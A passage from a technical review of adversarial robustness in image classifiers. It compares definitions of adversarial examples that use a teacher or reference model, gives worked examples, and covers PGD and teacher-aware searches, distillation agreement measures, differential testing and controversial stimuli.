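A disagreement between the model and the reference about the original input is an ordinary error. If the reference changes its answer on the altered input, the model may change its answer too without the input counting as adversarial. This second condition excludes the real changes of class that are a problem for the corrupted-instance definition.

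The choice of standard also bears on the dispute over whether robustness and accuracy conflict. Suggala and colleagues considered training that minimises the ordinary error plus $\lambda$ times the adversarial risk. If the reference always picks the most probable class, and training can choose among all possible functions, the best model also picks the most probable class for any $\lambda$, so there is no trade-off. Under the older definition, which lacks the condition $t(x') = t(x)$, this holds for every $\lambda$ only if the most probable class is constant in almost every ball. In their example, points fill two squares with a gap of 2 between them, and 30% of the labels are wrong at random, so no model can have an error rate below 30%. Training with the older definition reached 30% for radii up to 1, half the gap, and could do worse at larger radii.

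The trade-off returns when the reference is imperfect, because a larger $\lambda$ brings the trained model closer to the reference, including its mistakes. Suggala and colleagues suggested using a "teacher" network in place of people when nobody can consult people often enough, but a teacher network always makes some mistakes.

### When the teacher changes its answer

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Robustness in Teacher-Student Setting*, used a network as the reference and treated its output as the truth everywhere, so that by definition the teacher has no adversarial examples. They distinguished two searches for inputs that fool the student. Write $p(x)$ for the teacher's output, $q(x)$ for the student's, and $L$ for a loss that grows as the two move apart. The oracle-adversarial input is

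$$x' = \arg\max_{x' \in B_\varepsilon(x)} L\big(q(x'),\, p(x')\big)$$

and the data-adversarial input is

$$x' = \arg\max_{x' \in B_\varepsilon(x)} L\big(q(x'),\, y\big), \qquad y = t(x)$$

The first search recomputes the teacher's output at every candidate input, which means following gradients through both networks. Because it maximises the numerical gap between their outputs, it can end at an input where the outputs differ widely but both networks still choose the same class. The second search keeps the original input's label, so it assumes that the teacher's answer is constant in the ball.

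Yang and colleagues distinguish their set-up from distillation, because their teacher represents the ground truth. Lamb and colleagues applied the comparison to students that engineers might actually deploy. In symbols, an original input $x$ is an adversarial disagreement example if

$$f(x) = t(x) \quad \text{and} \quad f(x') \neq t(x') \ \text{ for some } x' \in B_\varepsilon(x)$$

The name applies to the original input $x$, not the altered one. Unlike Suggala and colleagues' definition, this one allows the teacher's answer to change, so it also covers cases where the teacher's answer changes but the student's stays the same. Tramèr and colleagues' invariance examples have the same form, with people in place of the teacher.

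Lamb and colleagues also compare confidences. A student is an $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-faithful imitator of its teacher around $x$ if no class confidence differs by more than $\delta$ anywhere in the ball:

$$\max_{x' \in B_\varepsilon(x)} \|p(x') - q(x')\|_\infty \le \delta$$

Here $p$ and $q$ are confidences after softmax. If the teacher has confidence 0.99 in "3" and the student 0.55, they agree on the class, but $\delta$ has to be at least 0.44.

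### A teacher that may abstain

Every definition so far starts from an original input. Ma and Ying (2020), in *Achieving Adversarial Robustness Requires An Active Teacher*, dropped it. They let the teacher answer "uncertain", written $U$, and called any input $x$ adversarial if

$$t(x) \neq U \quad \text{and} \quad f(x) \neq t(x)$$

A student is strongly robust if no such input exists anywhere. The student may give any output where the teacher is uncertain, so it does not have to copy the teacher's exact boundary. The teacher is usually a person, but Ma and Ying also describe using a network as the teacher for distillation. With two classes, this network outputs a label only when its confidence in one class exceeds 0.99.

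The teacher-based definition drops the requirement that an adversarial example lie within a fixed distance of the original input, because distance is a poor guide to what people see. In one optical illusion, a change of Euclidean length 43 turns a face into two fishes, while noise of length 89 leaves the face looking the same.

Ball robustness and strong robustness can each occur without the other. Suppose a teacher classifies points in a square by their first coordinate, answering A when it is at least 0.5 and B when it is at most −0.5. The training points all lie in two opposite corners, where both coordinates are at least 0.5 or both are at most −0.5. A student that puts its boundary as far as possible from these points will classify by the sign of the coordinates' sum. No Euclidean change shorter than 0.7 can move a training point across that boundary, yet at (0.6, −0.9) the teacher answers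 A and the student answers B. A student can also be strongly robust without being ball robust. If the teacher reports which of two numbers is larger, a student that always matches it must change its answer when two nearly equal numbers swap order, so arbitrarily small changes can flip its answer.

A weaker version requires the student to match the teacher only on inputs that a stated attack can produce. The attack generates a family of input distributions, and on each one the student must match the teacher on more than a share $1-\epsilon$ of the inputs on which the teacher is certain. If the attack allows every distribution within a set distance of the data, a single point of disagreement is enough to fail the student, because one of the distributions can put all its probability on that point. If the attack moves each input once, by a fixed rule, the result is an ordinary percentage of agreement.

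The table compares the definitions.

| Definition | Must the two agree on the original? | Limit on the change | May the reference's answer change? | What is compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle (2016) | No | Distance in the oracle's features | No | Classes |
| Base classifier (2019) | Yes | Perturbation ball | No | Classes |
| Abstaining teacher (2020) | There is no original | None | Yes | Classes, where the teacher is certain |
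| Oracle-adversarial input (2021) | No | Perturbation ball | Yes | Logits or confidences |
| Adversarial disagreement example (2023) | Yes | Perturbation ball | Yes | Classes |
| Faithful imitator (2023) | No | Perturbation ball | Yes | Confidences |

### Three students on a line

An example with a single number as input shows how disagreement relates to the label-based definitions. The true class is positive from 0 upwards. The teacher is slightly wrong and classifies inputs as positive only from 0.1. Student A classifies them as positive from 0.3, student B from 0.1 and student C from 0. An original input counts under a definition if some input within a radius of 0.2 meets that definition's condition.

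| Student and input | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A at 0.4 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| A at −0.12 | no | no | yes | no |
| B at 0.2 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| C at 0.15 | yes | yes | no | yes |

For student A at 0.4, the altered input 0.2 counts as adversarial in all four columns, because the student answers "negative" there while the teacher's answer, the true class and the student's original answer are all positive. At −0.12, the ball runs from −0.32 to 0.08. Student A and the teacher both answer "negative" throughout it, but the true class becomes positive at 0, so the inputs from 0 to 0.08 are adversarial only under the error-region definition.

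B is an exact copy of the teacher, so the two never disagree, even between 0 and 0.1, where both are wrong. C is never wrong, but at 0.15 it counts under three of the four definitions. It counts under prediction change and corrupted instance because its answer changes at 0, as it should. It also counts under disagreement because at 0.05 C is right and the teacher is wrong.

The same arithmetic gives the total length of the line on which each student's inputs count:

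| Student | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |

Under the error region definition, C is the best student because it is never wrong, and A is the worst because it is wrong most often. Under the disagreement definition, B is perfect, and A and C tie. They tie partly because inputs on which the student and teacher already disagree do not count as adversarial disagreement examples, which excludes the inputs between 0.1 and 0.3 for A. If those inputs counted, A's total would be 0.6 and C's 0.5. This is why Lamb and colleagues' summary score, distillation agreement, also counts disagreement on the original input as a failure.

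If the teacher were the base classifier in Suggala and colleagues' definition, the totals for A and C would each fall from 0.4 to 0.2. C's disagreement with the teacher at 0.15 would no longer count, because it begins only after the teacher has changed its answer. C would still count just below 0, where it switches to "positive" before the teacher does.

Yang and colleagues' two searches also give different results here. For student B at 0.2, the data-adversarial search finds 0.05, where B no longer gives the original label. It counts this as an error, even though the teacher's label changes too and B copies it correctly. The oracle-adversarial search finds nothing.

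### Why a student departs from its teacher away from the data

A student can match its teacher on every training input and still disagree with it on nearby inputs, because the teacher's outputs on the training inputs don't fully determine its outputs elsewhere. For example, suppose a teacher's neuron (a single computing unit) multiplies two pixel values by weights of 1 and 0 and adds the results. If the second pixel is 0 in every training image, a student's neuron with weights of 1 and 5 gives the same output on all of them. Raising the second pixel by 0.1 then raises the student's output by 0.5 but leaves the teacher's unchanged.

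Yang and colleagues proved a general form of this for networks with two layers. If the data fill only some directions, training has fully converged, and a technical condition holds, each teacher neuron has a counterpart in the student whose weights match in those directions. The student's weights in the remaining directions are unconstrained and depend partly on their random starting values. Suggala and colleagues reached a similar result for a linear classifier on two groups of points that vary in only a few directions. Ordinary training brought the error to zero, yet small changes in the unused directions could make the classifier wrong on at least 95% of inputs without changing the reference's answer.

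Ma and Ying demonstrated the problem using pictures of squares and disks. In the training images every square had a texture and no disk did, so texture and shape predicted the label equally well. A network trained on 1,000 of these images was almost perfectly accurate on similar test images, but its accuracy fell to nearly 0% on images in which the disks had the texture instead of the squares. When Ma and Ying filtered out most of the texture first, accuracy on the swapped images was nearly as high as on the ordinary ones.

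The filter works because someone knew that shape was what mattered. Ma and Ying argue from this that robustness needs an active teacher, one that labels examples and also explains how it classifies them. In another experiment, the teacher compares the first and last of 100 numbers. A linear student trained on all 100 gives some weight to the other 98, and small changes to those can flip its answer. A student told which two numbers matter learns the weights −2.01 and 1.98. It still fails when the two numbers are nearly equal, such as 0.90 and 0.91, but if the teacher adds that its own weights are whole numbers, rounding the student's weights makes it match the teacher exactly.

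Their theoretical argument supports the same conclusion less strongly. It uses parity rules on strings of $d$ bits, with training data that contain only two different strings. A student that can ask only how strongly a chosen feature correlates with the teacher's answers cannot learn every such rule with a number of questions polynomial in $d$. A student that knows the rule is a parity needs just $d+1$ questions. But only the second student can ask for the teacher's answer to a single string, so the comparison does not isolate the value of the explanation. When the teacher is a network, a student can always ask about single inputs.

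Yang and colleagues tested the link between matching neurons and robustness on CIFAR-10. The teacher was a small four-layer network, and the student had about 10% more channels per layer. They trained students either on ordinary images or on oracle-adversarial inputs, with changes of up to 10/255 per pixel. They call the score robust accuracy, but it measures agreement with the teacher, because the teacher supplies the correct answers. After 300 passes through the data, the student trained on oracle-adversarial inputs scored 88.2% under a strong attack that limited the largest change to any pixel, while the student trained on ordinary images scored 74.4%. Under an attack built on a different network, the scores were much closer, at 47.0% and 43.5%.

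Even without adversarial training, a student's score depends on what it copies from the teacher. A student trained to match the teacher's logits scored 62.8%, and one trained only on the teacher's chosen classes scored 25.8%. The logit-matching student had the same kind of training as the student that scored 74.4%, so scores from different comparisons can't be compared directly. In general, the more closely a student's neurons followed the teacher's, the higher it scored. This is a correlation across training methods, and something else about those methods could cause both.

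One result fits the theory less well. If unused directions were the main weakness, training on inputs far from the usual directions of the data should help most. Yang and colleagues ran the search twice on each image, from different starting points. They trained one student on the results nearer to those directions and another on the results farther away. The first student scored about 89% and the second about 83%, even when the attack used the farther inputs. The two sets of inputs came from the same search and may not have differed much, but the result suggests that a student also disagrees with its teacher in directions that the data cover. Yang and colleagues always trained on oracle-adversarial inputs, so their results do not show how data-adversarial inputs would have compared.

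Treating the teacher as the standard also helps explain a puzzling result. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, networks trained on adversarial images with apparently wrong labels did well on ordinary test images. Yang and colleagues point out that the labels were another network's actual predictions for those altered images. A student could therefore learn that network's behaviour from the labels, even though they didn't match what the images showed.

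### Relying on the teacher

Disagreement can be measured without labels, which is its main practical advantage. Anyone with both networks can compare them on unlabelled photographs or altered images, and can use the gradients of both to search for the inputs on which they disagree most. If the two models choose different classes, we know even without a label that at least one of them is wrong.

Comparing the student with its teacher also separates two causes of error that robust accuracy counts together. A student may misclassify an altered image because it copied its teacher poorly or because it accurately copied its teacher's mistake. Better distillation can fix only the first problem. Lamb and colleagues therefore measure the robustness of the distillation process by the number of adversarial disagreement examples in a test set.

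The obvious objection is that all this takes the teacher's answers on trust, as students B and C on the line show. Part of the reply is that agreement carries over whatever is known about the teacher. If a student is wrong about an altered input, then either the teacher is wrong about it too or the two disagree. It follows that

$$\text{Risk}_\varepsilon(f) \;\le\; \text{Risk}_\varepsilon(t) + \Pr_x\left[\,\exists\, x' \in B_\varepsilon(x) : f(x') \neq t(x')\,\right]$$

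where both risks are error-region risks. Suppose a company has shown that its teacher is wrong somewhere in the ball for at most 5% of inputs, and that a student disagrees with the teacher somewhere in the ball for at most 3%. The student is then wrong for at most 8%. The 5% still requires true classes, but the company has to establish it only once and can use it for every student of that teacher. The bound is of little use for a student like C, whose disagreements are all improvements.

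Letting the teacher abstain can keep a better student from being marked wrong where the teacher is mistaken. Suppose the teacher on the line answers "uncertain" from 0 up to 0.2. C now matches the teacher wherever the teacher gives an answer, while A still disagrees with it between 0.2 and 0.3. This works because the teacher's mistakes lie inside the range where it abstains. A network that is confident about its mistakes would not abstain there, and a teacher that abstains too often leaves much of the student's behaviour unchecked.

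People can also label only the inputs on which the two models disagree. For C, they would find that the student was right every time. For B, there would be nothing to label, and its errors would remain. Finding the errors that a student shares with its teacher therefore requires another standard.

### People as the teacher

For images, that standard is usually human judgement, which the oracle stood for in 2016. People are hard to use as teachers because they have no gradients that a program can follow and cannot label the thousands of candidates that a search goes through. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (March 2026), Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli avoid asking people by comparing all the images that a network confidently puts in a class with natural photographs of that class.

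They call the first set the network's perceptual manifold for the class $i$:

$$\{x \in [0,1]^D : q_i(x) > 0.9\}$$

$D$ is the number of values in an image, which is 3,072 for CIFAR-10 (32 × 32 pixels in three colours). To draw a sample, they start from random noise and change it step by step to raise the network's confidence in the class, until it passes 0.9. They then measure in how many directions the samples vary. If $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the samples along the $j$-th principal direction, the participation ratio is

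$$d = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

It equals 3,072 if all 3,072 directions have the same variance and 1 if a single direction has all of it.

The ratio was about 3,060 for a standard network that classifies 94.78% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly but has a robust accuracy of 0%, and about 10 for natural images of a class. A second method, based on distances between neighbouring samples, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for natural images. On ImageNet, whose larger photographs have 150,528 values each, a standard network's ratio was over 130,000, compared with about 20 for natural images. Salvatore and colleagues call the gap exponential misalignment because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. The gap also appeared in CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, where the set for "a photo of a bedroom" had about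 as many dimensions as the set for a string of random letters.

They propose that this is why adversarial examples exist. If the images that a network accepts as cats fill nearly the whole space, every picture of a dog lies close to one of them. More robust networks should then have smaller sets. Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, the dimension fell as robust accuracy rose, and the distance from random noise to the set increased. Even the most robust networks still had a ratio of about 250. Most samples looked like noise to people, including all those shown from a network with 43% robust accuracy. In a network with 71%, a few classes with low dimension gave a recognisable horse, dog and deer.

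The correlation probably comes in part from how the samples are made. Random noise already varies in all 3,072 directions, and a fragile network becomes confident after a tiny change to it, so its samples keep nearly the full spread of the original noise. A robust network requires larger changes, which pull the samples together. The dimension may therefore be as much another measure of fragility as its cause. The figure for people is an estimate too. It covers only photographs in a data set, while people would also recognise cartoons, sketches and damaged pictures of a cat. Still, people clearly would not call the noise images cats, as the networks do with high confidence.

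These noise images fall outside most of the definitions above. Ma and Ying's definition covers inputs on which the teacher is sure and the student is wrong. It excludes the noise images because a person asked to choose among the ten classes would answer "uncertain". Salvatore and colleagues found vast numbers of inputs on which only the student is sure. A faithful-imitator test would include the noise images if the teacher's low confidence could be put into numbers, which is easy when the teacher is a network but hard when it is a person.

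## Finding the inputs and counting them

To apply a definition with a perturbation ball, researchers must determine whether any input in the ball meets some condition. Even a small image has far too many neighbours to check one by one, so they search instead. They pick a quantity that rises as an input comes closer to meeting the condition, change the input in small steps to increase that quantity, and count the test inputs for which the search succeeds. The results depend on the quantity they pick, and a search that is good at finding misclassified inputs can be poor at finding inputs on which the student and teacher disagree.

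### Searching against the label

The standard search is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put forward as the strongest attack that relies only on gradients. It needs a loss $L$ that is large when the model is wrong, usually the cross-entropy between the label $y$ and the model's confidences. A run goes as follows:

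1. Start at a random point in the ball around the original image.
2. Hold the network's weights fixed and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. For each pixel, this shows whether a higher or a lower value would raise the loss.
3. Move every pixel by the same small step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If a pixel has moved more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value, or out of its legal range, return it to the nearest permitted value. This is the projection.
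5. Repeat from step 2 a set number of times, then check the model's answer.

In symbols, with $\Pi$ for the projection, each step is

$$x_{k+1} = \Pi\big(x_k + \alpha\, \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_k, y))\big)$$

The method is called "descent" because increasing the loss is the same as decreasing its negative. A single step of size $\varepsilon$ from the original image gives the formula that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed in 2014.

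Suppose a student model gives the two-value input $(a, b)$ the score $3a + b$, and its teacher gives it $2a + 2b$. Each model answers "positive" when its score is above zero. The original input is (0.1, 0), and its true class is positive. The radius is 0.2 in the maximum-change norm, so $a$ can range from −0.1 to 0.3 and $b$ from −0.2 to 0.2. Both models classify the original input correctly, with a score of 0.3 from the student and 0.2 from the teacher.

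Lowering either input value lowers the student's score, which raises the loss against the label "positive". From the original input, four steps of 0.05 lead to (−0.1, −0.2), a corner of the ball, and the projection cancels any further steps. The student's score there is −0.5, so the search has found an adversarial example. The teacher's score at the same point is −0.6, so both models give the same wrong label.

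For a real network the loss has many peaks, and PGD climbs whichever one is near its starting point. Mądry and colleagues tested how much this matters by restarting the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The peaks they found were far apart but very similar in height. They inferred that other gradient-based attacks would rarely do much better, but accepted that isolated higher peaks could exist and that nobody can be certain an attack has found the worst input. They measured the loss against the label and did not study the gap between two networks.

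### Searching against the teacher

PGD can find inputs on which a student and its teacher disagree if the loss is changed. *AdvFunMatch* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) uses the KL divergence $D(p(x')\,\|\,q(x'))$ between the teacher's and the student's confidences at the altered input, and calls the results mismatched examples. This is a version of the oracle-adversarial search that Yang and colleagues described two years earlier. In one of the paper's illustrations, an ordinary adversarial example moves both models away from the correct class but leaves their confidences largely similar, while the mismatched example makes their confidences differ.

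The new loss replaces a fixed label with the teacher's confidences, which change whenever the input does. A program can recompute them at every step and still treat them as constants when it calculates the gradient. The gradient then accounts for the input's effect on the student's output but not on the teacher's.

In the linear example, the student's score starts 0.1 above the teacher's. To widen this gap, a search that treats the teacher's output as a constant raises the student's score by increasing both $a$ and $b$, and ends at (0.3, 0.2). But the teacher's score rises by the same amount, so the gap is still 0.1. A search that follows gradients through both models increases the difference between the scores, $(3a + b) - (2a + 2b) = a - b$. It raises $a$, lowers $b$ and ends at (0.3, −0.2), where the gap is 0.5, the widest in the ball.

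| Altered input | Student's score | Teacher's score | Gap | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.1, −0.2) | −0.5 | −0.6 | 0.1 | Both are wrong and agree |
| (0.3, 0.2) | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 | Both are right |
| (0.3, −0.2) | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 | Both are right, with the widest gap |
| (−0.1, 0.2) | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | The student is wrong and they disagree |

Even the correct search for the widest gap therefore ends at an input that both models assign to the same class. The disagreement at (−0.1, 0.2) is on another peak. A search that starts where $b$ is larger than $a$, such as at (0, 0.1), climbs that peak and finds the disagreement, so it helps to restart from several random points. Random restarts also help when the student and teacher have identical confidences at the original input. The divergence is at its minimum there and its gradient is zero, so a search from that point never moves.

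Comparing the two answers at every step, not only at the end, also helps. With steps of 0.01, the search against the label passes through (0.04, −0.06), where the student's score is 0.06 and the teacher's is −0.04, so the models disagree. Two steps later both scores are negative and the models agree again.

Wu and colleagues measured the effect of the teacher's gradient on CIFAR-10. Two steps through both networks produced larger divergences than ten steps against the label. They also trained a student on the inputs from each kind of search and tested all the students with the same standard set of attacks, at a radius of 8/255:

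| Search that supplied the training inputs | Steps | Accuracy on unaltered images (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against the label | 10 | 85.42 | 48.99 |
| Against the teacher, its gradient ignored | 2 | 81.50 | 44.81 |
| Against the teacher, its gradient ignored | 10 | 84.36 | 49.96 |
| Against the teacher, through both networks | 2 | 87.93 | 51.47 |
| Against the teacher, through both networks | 10 | 86.67 | 52.53 |

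Ignoring the teacher's gradient lowered robust accuracy by 2.6 points when the search took ten steps and by 6.7 points when it took two. A short search has too few steps to correct a poor direction, so the direction of each step matters more. The two-step searches also used larger steps, 8/255 instead of the usual 2/255. Robust accuracy after training is only indirect evidence of how well a search works, but it supports the same conclusion as the divergences.

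Each step through both networks takes longer because it also runs the teacher forwards and backwards. Two such steps take less time than ten steps through the student alone only if a pass through the teacher takes less than four times as long as a pass through the student. With a fairly small teacher, Wu and colleagues needed 35 seconds to process the training set once, compared with 98 seconds for the ten-step search. With a much larger teacher, they needed 94 seconds, compared with 56 for the ten-step search. The method also requires the teacher's gradients, which a company that sells answers through an online interface does not usually provide.

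The search in *CARD* (2026) instead compares the teacher's output on the altered input with the student's output on the original. In the linear example it would lead to (−0.1, −0.2), where the teacher's score of −0.6 is 0.9 below the student's original 0.3. The search finds where the teacher moves furthest from the student's original answer, but the two models may agree on the altered input, as they do here. This suits *CARD*, which uses the inputs to adjust the teacher to the student.

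The share of ordinary adversarial examples that also expose a disagreement depends on the pair of models. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2024), in *DiffGAN*, cite an MNIST experiment by Tian and colleagues in which the models being compared gave different answers on only 18 of 10,000 adversarial examples. Lee and Chung (2025), in *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, altered CIFAR-10 images to fool a student. They counted an alteration as transferable if the teacher's confidences on the altered image were at least as close to its confidences under its own worst alteration as to its confidences on the original image. For four robust teachers, the share of transferable alterations was 15%, 20%, 68% and 98%. An attack on the student will therefore expose many disagreements with some teachers and far fewer with others. However, the criterion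 compares confidences, so a teacher can meet it and still choose the correct class.

### Three measures and an inequality

Once a search has run on a whole test set, there are three common ways to summarise the results. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model classifies correctly throughout the ball:

$$R(f) = \Pr_x\left[\, f(x') = c(x) \ \text{ for all } x' \in B_\varepsilon(x)\,\right]$$

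Distillation agreement is the share of inputs on which student and teacher choose the same class throughout the ball:

$$A = \Pr_x\left[\, f(x') = t(x') \ \text{ for all } x' \in B_\varepsilon(x)\,\right]$$

The maximum confidence gap is the smallest $\delta$ for which the student is an $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-faithful imitator of its teacher around a given input. Researchers usually average it over the test set.

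In the linear example, the input (0.1, 0) counts as a failure in the student's robust accuracy, the teacher's robust accuracy and their agreement. A score $s$ gives a confidence of $1/(1+e^{-s})$ in "positive", so at (0.3, −0.2) the two models' confidences are 0.67 and 0.55, and the maximum confidence gap is 0.12.

The bound on error-region risk in the previous section has a counterpart for robust accuracy and agreement. Suppose the teacher is correct throughout the ball for 70% of inputs, and the student matches it throughout the ball for 91%. At most 30% + 9% = 39% of inputs have either problem, so the student is correct throughout the ball for at least 61%. In general,

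$$R(f) \;\ge\; R(t) + A - 1$$

The same result holds with the two models swapped, so their robust accuracies differ by at most $1 - A$. Equal robust accuracies do not imply that $1 - A$ is small, because the two models may fail on different images.

The 61% is a guarantee only if the 70% and the 91% are true minimums. Proving that requires certificates for both figures, because an attack can only show that failures exist. When an attack finds no failure for an input, a better attack might still succeed, so robust accuracy or agreement measured with an attack can be too high but not too low. If a stronger attack reduced the 70% to 64% and the 91% to 83%, the inequality would give only 47%.

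### How far students depart from robust teachers

Lamb and colleagues used all three measures on teachers already trained to resist attack. They trained one such teacher each for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, and distilled four students from each, between 38% and 53% smaller than the teacher. One student learned by standard distillation on unaltered images, and the other three learned from altered images. Two of those three used ARD and RSLAD, respectively, which compare the student's output on the altered image with the teacher's output on the original. The third used faithful distillation, which compares both models' outputs on the altered image.

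To estimate robust accuracy and agreement, they ran 50 steps of PGD, each $2.5\varepsilon/50$ long, for a total of $2.5\varepsilon$, which is enough to cross the ball. For agreement, they maximised the cross-entropy between the student's confidences and the teacher's chosen class. The chosen class stays constant until it jumps to another, so it has no useful gradient. The search therefore uses only the student's gradient, and it may miss disagreements that a search through both networks would find.

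Reproducing the agreement score also requires correcting a misprint in Lamb and colleagues' Definition 3, where the condition on the altered input has "=" instead of "≠". As printed, the definition would count every input on which the models originally agree as an adversarial disagreement example, because the original input is itself in the ball. Every student would then have an agreement of zero.

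The table gives each student's agreement with its teacher, followed by its robust accuracy, in per cent.

| Data set and radius | Teacher's robust accuracy | Standard | ARD | RSLAD | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 94.9 | 90.2 / 88.7 | 94.3 / 93.0 | 95.1 / 93.8 | 95.6 / 93.4 |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 90.0 | 68.7 / 65.6 | 90.0 / 86.7 | 90.3 / 87.0 | 91.1 / 86.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 8/255 | 83.8 | 76.4 / 72.3 | 91.7 / 82.9 | 93.1 / 83.5 | 90.3 / 82.4 |
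| Fashion-MNIST, 20/255 | 72.2 | 43.6 / 37.7 | 77.6 / 67.3 | 81.7 / 68.6 | 78.8 / 67.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 58 | 42 / 36 | 61 / 53 | 62 / 48 | 71 / 56 |
| CIFAR-10, 20/255 | 27 | 13 / 5 | 31 / 21 | 34 / 21 | 43 / 25 |

A robust teacher does not by itself make a student robust or faithful. On unaltered MNIST digits, the standard student is about 97% accurate, like the others, but at a radius of 0.2 it agrees with its teacher on only 68.7% of inputs, while the others agree on 90% or more. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the standard student agrees with its teacher on 42% of images and the faithful student on 71%.

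Agreement and robust accuracy do not always rank the students the same way. On MNIST at 0.2, the faithful student has the highest agreement, but RSLAD and ARD both have higher robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, ARD and RSLAD are almost level on agreement but five points apart on robust accuracy. The CIFAR-10 figures seem to come from a sample of perhaps 100 images, because they are all whole percentages and the teacher's accuracy on unaltered images is 72% in this comparison but 63% on the full test set. In a sample of that size, a five-point gap could easily be due to chance, but a gap as wide as 42% to 71% is much too large.

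The inequality holds for every student at every radius that Lamb and colleagues tested, though it can be loose. For the faithful CIFAR-10 student at 8/255, it gives a lower bound of 58 + 71 − 100 = 29%, and the measured robust accuracy is 56%. The teacher probably often fails on the same images on which the models disagree. The two models disagree somewhere in the ball for 29% of images, but comparing only their robust accuracies, which are within two points of each other, would suggest that the student is a nearly perfect copy.

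High agreement can also mean that a student has copied its teacher's weaknesses. On CIFAR-10 at 20/255, the faithful student's agreement is 43% and the teacher's robust accuracy is 27%. So for at least 16% of the images, the attack made the teacher misclassify the image but found no disagreement between student and teacher.

Students with higher agreement scores mostly have smaller average confidence gaps. On MNIST at 0.2, the search found an average gap of 0.258 for the standard student and 0.118 for the faithful one. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the figures were 0.388 and 0.245. On Fashion-MNIST, RSLAD, which had the highest agreement, also had the smallest gaps at every radius. These averages are lower limits, because a better search might find wider gaps. Proving an upper limit requires other methods.

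Lamb and colleagues show that such comparisons can depend heavily on the number of search steps, so an agreement score or a confidence gap means little unless that number is reported with it. On one Fashion-MNIST picture, a single step found a gap of 0.129 for the RSLAD student and 0.188 for the faithful student, apparently a clear win for RSLAD. After 50 steps the gaps were 0.1884 and 0.1879, and the order had reversed. On another picture the order switched twice as the number of steps increased. The final differences are tiny, so these students are effectively tied. With only one step, we would have measured a large difference that does not exist, probably because the RSLAD student's widest gap is harder to reach in one step.

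### Searching without a ball or a trusted model

Software engineers have long tested programs by giving the same input to several programs that do the same job. If the outputs differ, at least one program has a fault, so engineers can find faults without knowing the correct output. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) brought this method, called differential testing, to neural networks.

Their search starts from an unlabelled image that all the networks put in the same class $c$. It picks one network $j$ at random and changes the image to lower that network's confidence in $c$ while keeping the other networks' confidence high. If $q_k(x)_c$ is network $k$'s confidence in $c$, the search maximises

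$$\sum_{k \neq j} q_k(x)_c \;-\; \lambda_1\, q_j(x)_c \;+\; \lambda_2\, h(x)$$

where $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are weights. The last term, $h(x)$, is the output of a neuron that no test input has yet activated. Raising it pushes the search towards parts of the network that earlier tests left unused. In place of a ball, Pei and colleagues limited the kind of change. The search could brighten or darken the whole picture, or cover parts of it with rectangles, as dirt on a lens might. The changes could be as visible as they liked.

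They tested three networks on each of five tasks. From 2,000 starting inputs per network, they found between 1,969 and 1,996 differences on ImageNet photographs, between 827 and 1,968 on MNIST, and between 789 and 1,253 on PDF files that might contain malware. One self-driving network steered left on a photograph of a road but steered right, into the guardrail, on a slightly darker copy.

Pei and colleagues warn that the number of differences is a poor measure of a test's quality, because small changes to one image on which the models disagree can produce many more differences with the same cause. In one MNIST run, including the neuron term reduced the number of differences from 871 to 776 but made the images more varied. The three measures in the previous part avoid inflated counts by counting each test input at most once.

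Disagreements are harder for the search to find when the networks are nearly identical. Pei and colleagues compared an MNIST network with versions of itself trained on slightly different data. When the training sets differed by 10,000 images out of 60,000, the search needed 257 steps on average to find a difference. When they differed by 100 images, it needed 616, and when they differed by a single image, it found nothing within 1,000 steps. A lightly compressed copy of a network may be as hard to tell from the original, so a failed search is weak evidence that the two always agree.

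Differential testing also cannot expose a mistake that all the networks share. Pei and colleagues considered this a minor problem, since developers usually build and train their networks independently. That reasoning does not apply to a student, which learns by copying its teacher.

Their method needs gradients and a supply of starting images. Aghababaeyan and colleagues removed both requirements by searching the input space of an image generator with a genetic algorithm, which keeps and recombines images on which the two models disagree most and that differ most from one another. On eight pairs of classifiers, they found on average four times as many disagreements as an earlier method with the same budget, and more of the images were valid examples of the task.

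### Controversial stimuli

Psychologists and neuroscientists compare networks for another reason, which is to learn which of them sees most like a person. On ordinary photographs, good classifiers nearly all give the same answers, so human responses to those photographs cannot separate them. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, therefore built images on which two networks, $A$ and $B$, strongly disagree. For a chosen pair of classes, such as 7 and 3, they scored each image by

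$$\min\{\,q_A(7),\; 1 - q_A(3),\; q_B(3),\; 1 - q_B(7)\,\}$$

The score is high only if $A$ gives a high probability to 7 and a low one to 3, and $B$ does the reverse. If $A$ gives 0.95 to 7 and 0.02 to 3, while $B$ gives 0.80 to 3 and 0.10 to 7, the score is 0.80. Golan and colleagues started from random noise, followed the gradient of a smoothed version of this score, and treated 0.75 as high enough.

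Because the score is a minimum, high confidence in one network cannot offset low confidence in the other. The score is therefore a better guide to disagreements about class than the size of the gap. Within the ball of the linear example, it is highest at (0.12, −0.2), where the student outputs 0.16 and the teacher outputs −0.16, so the two models disagree.

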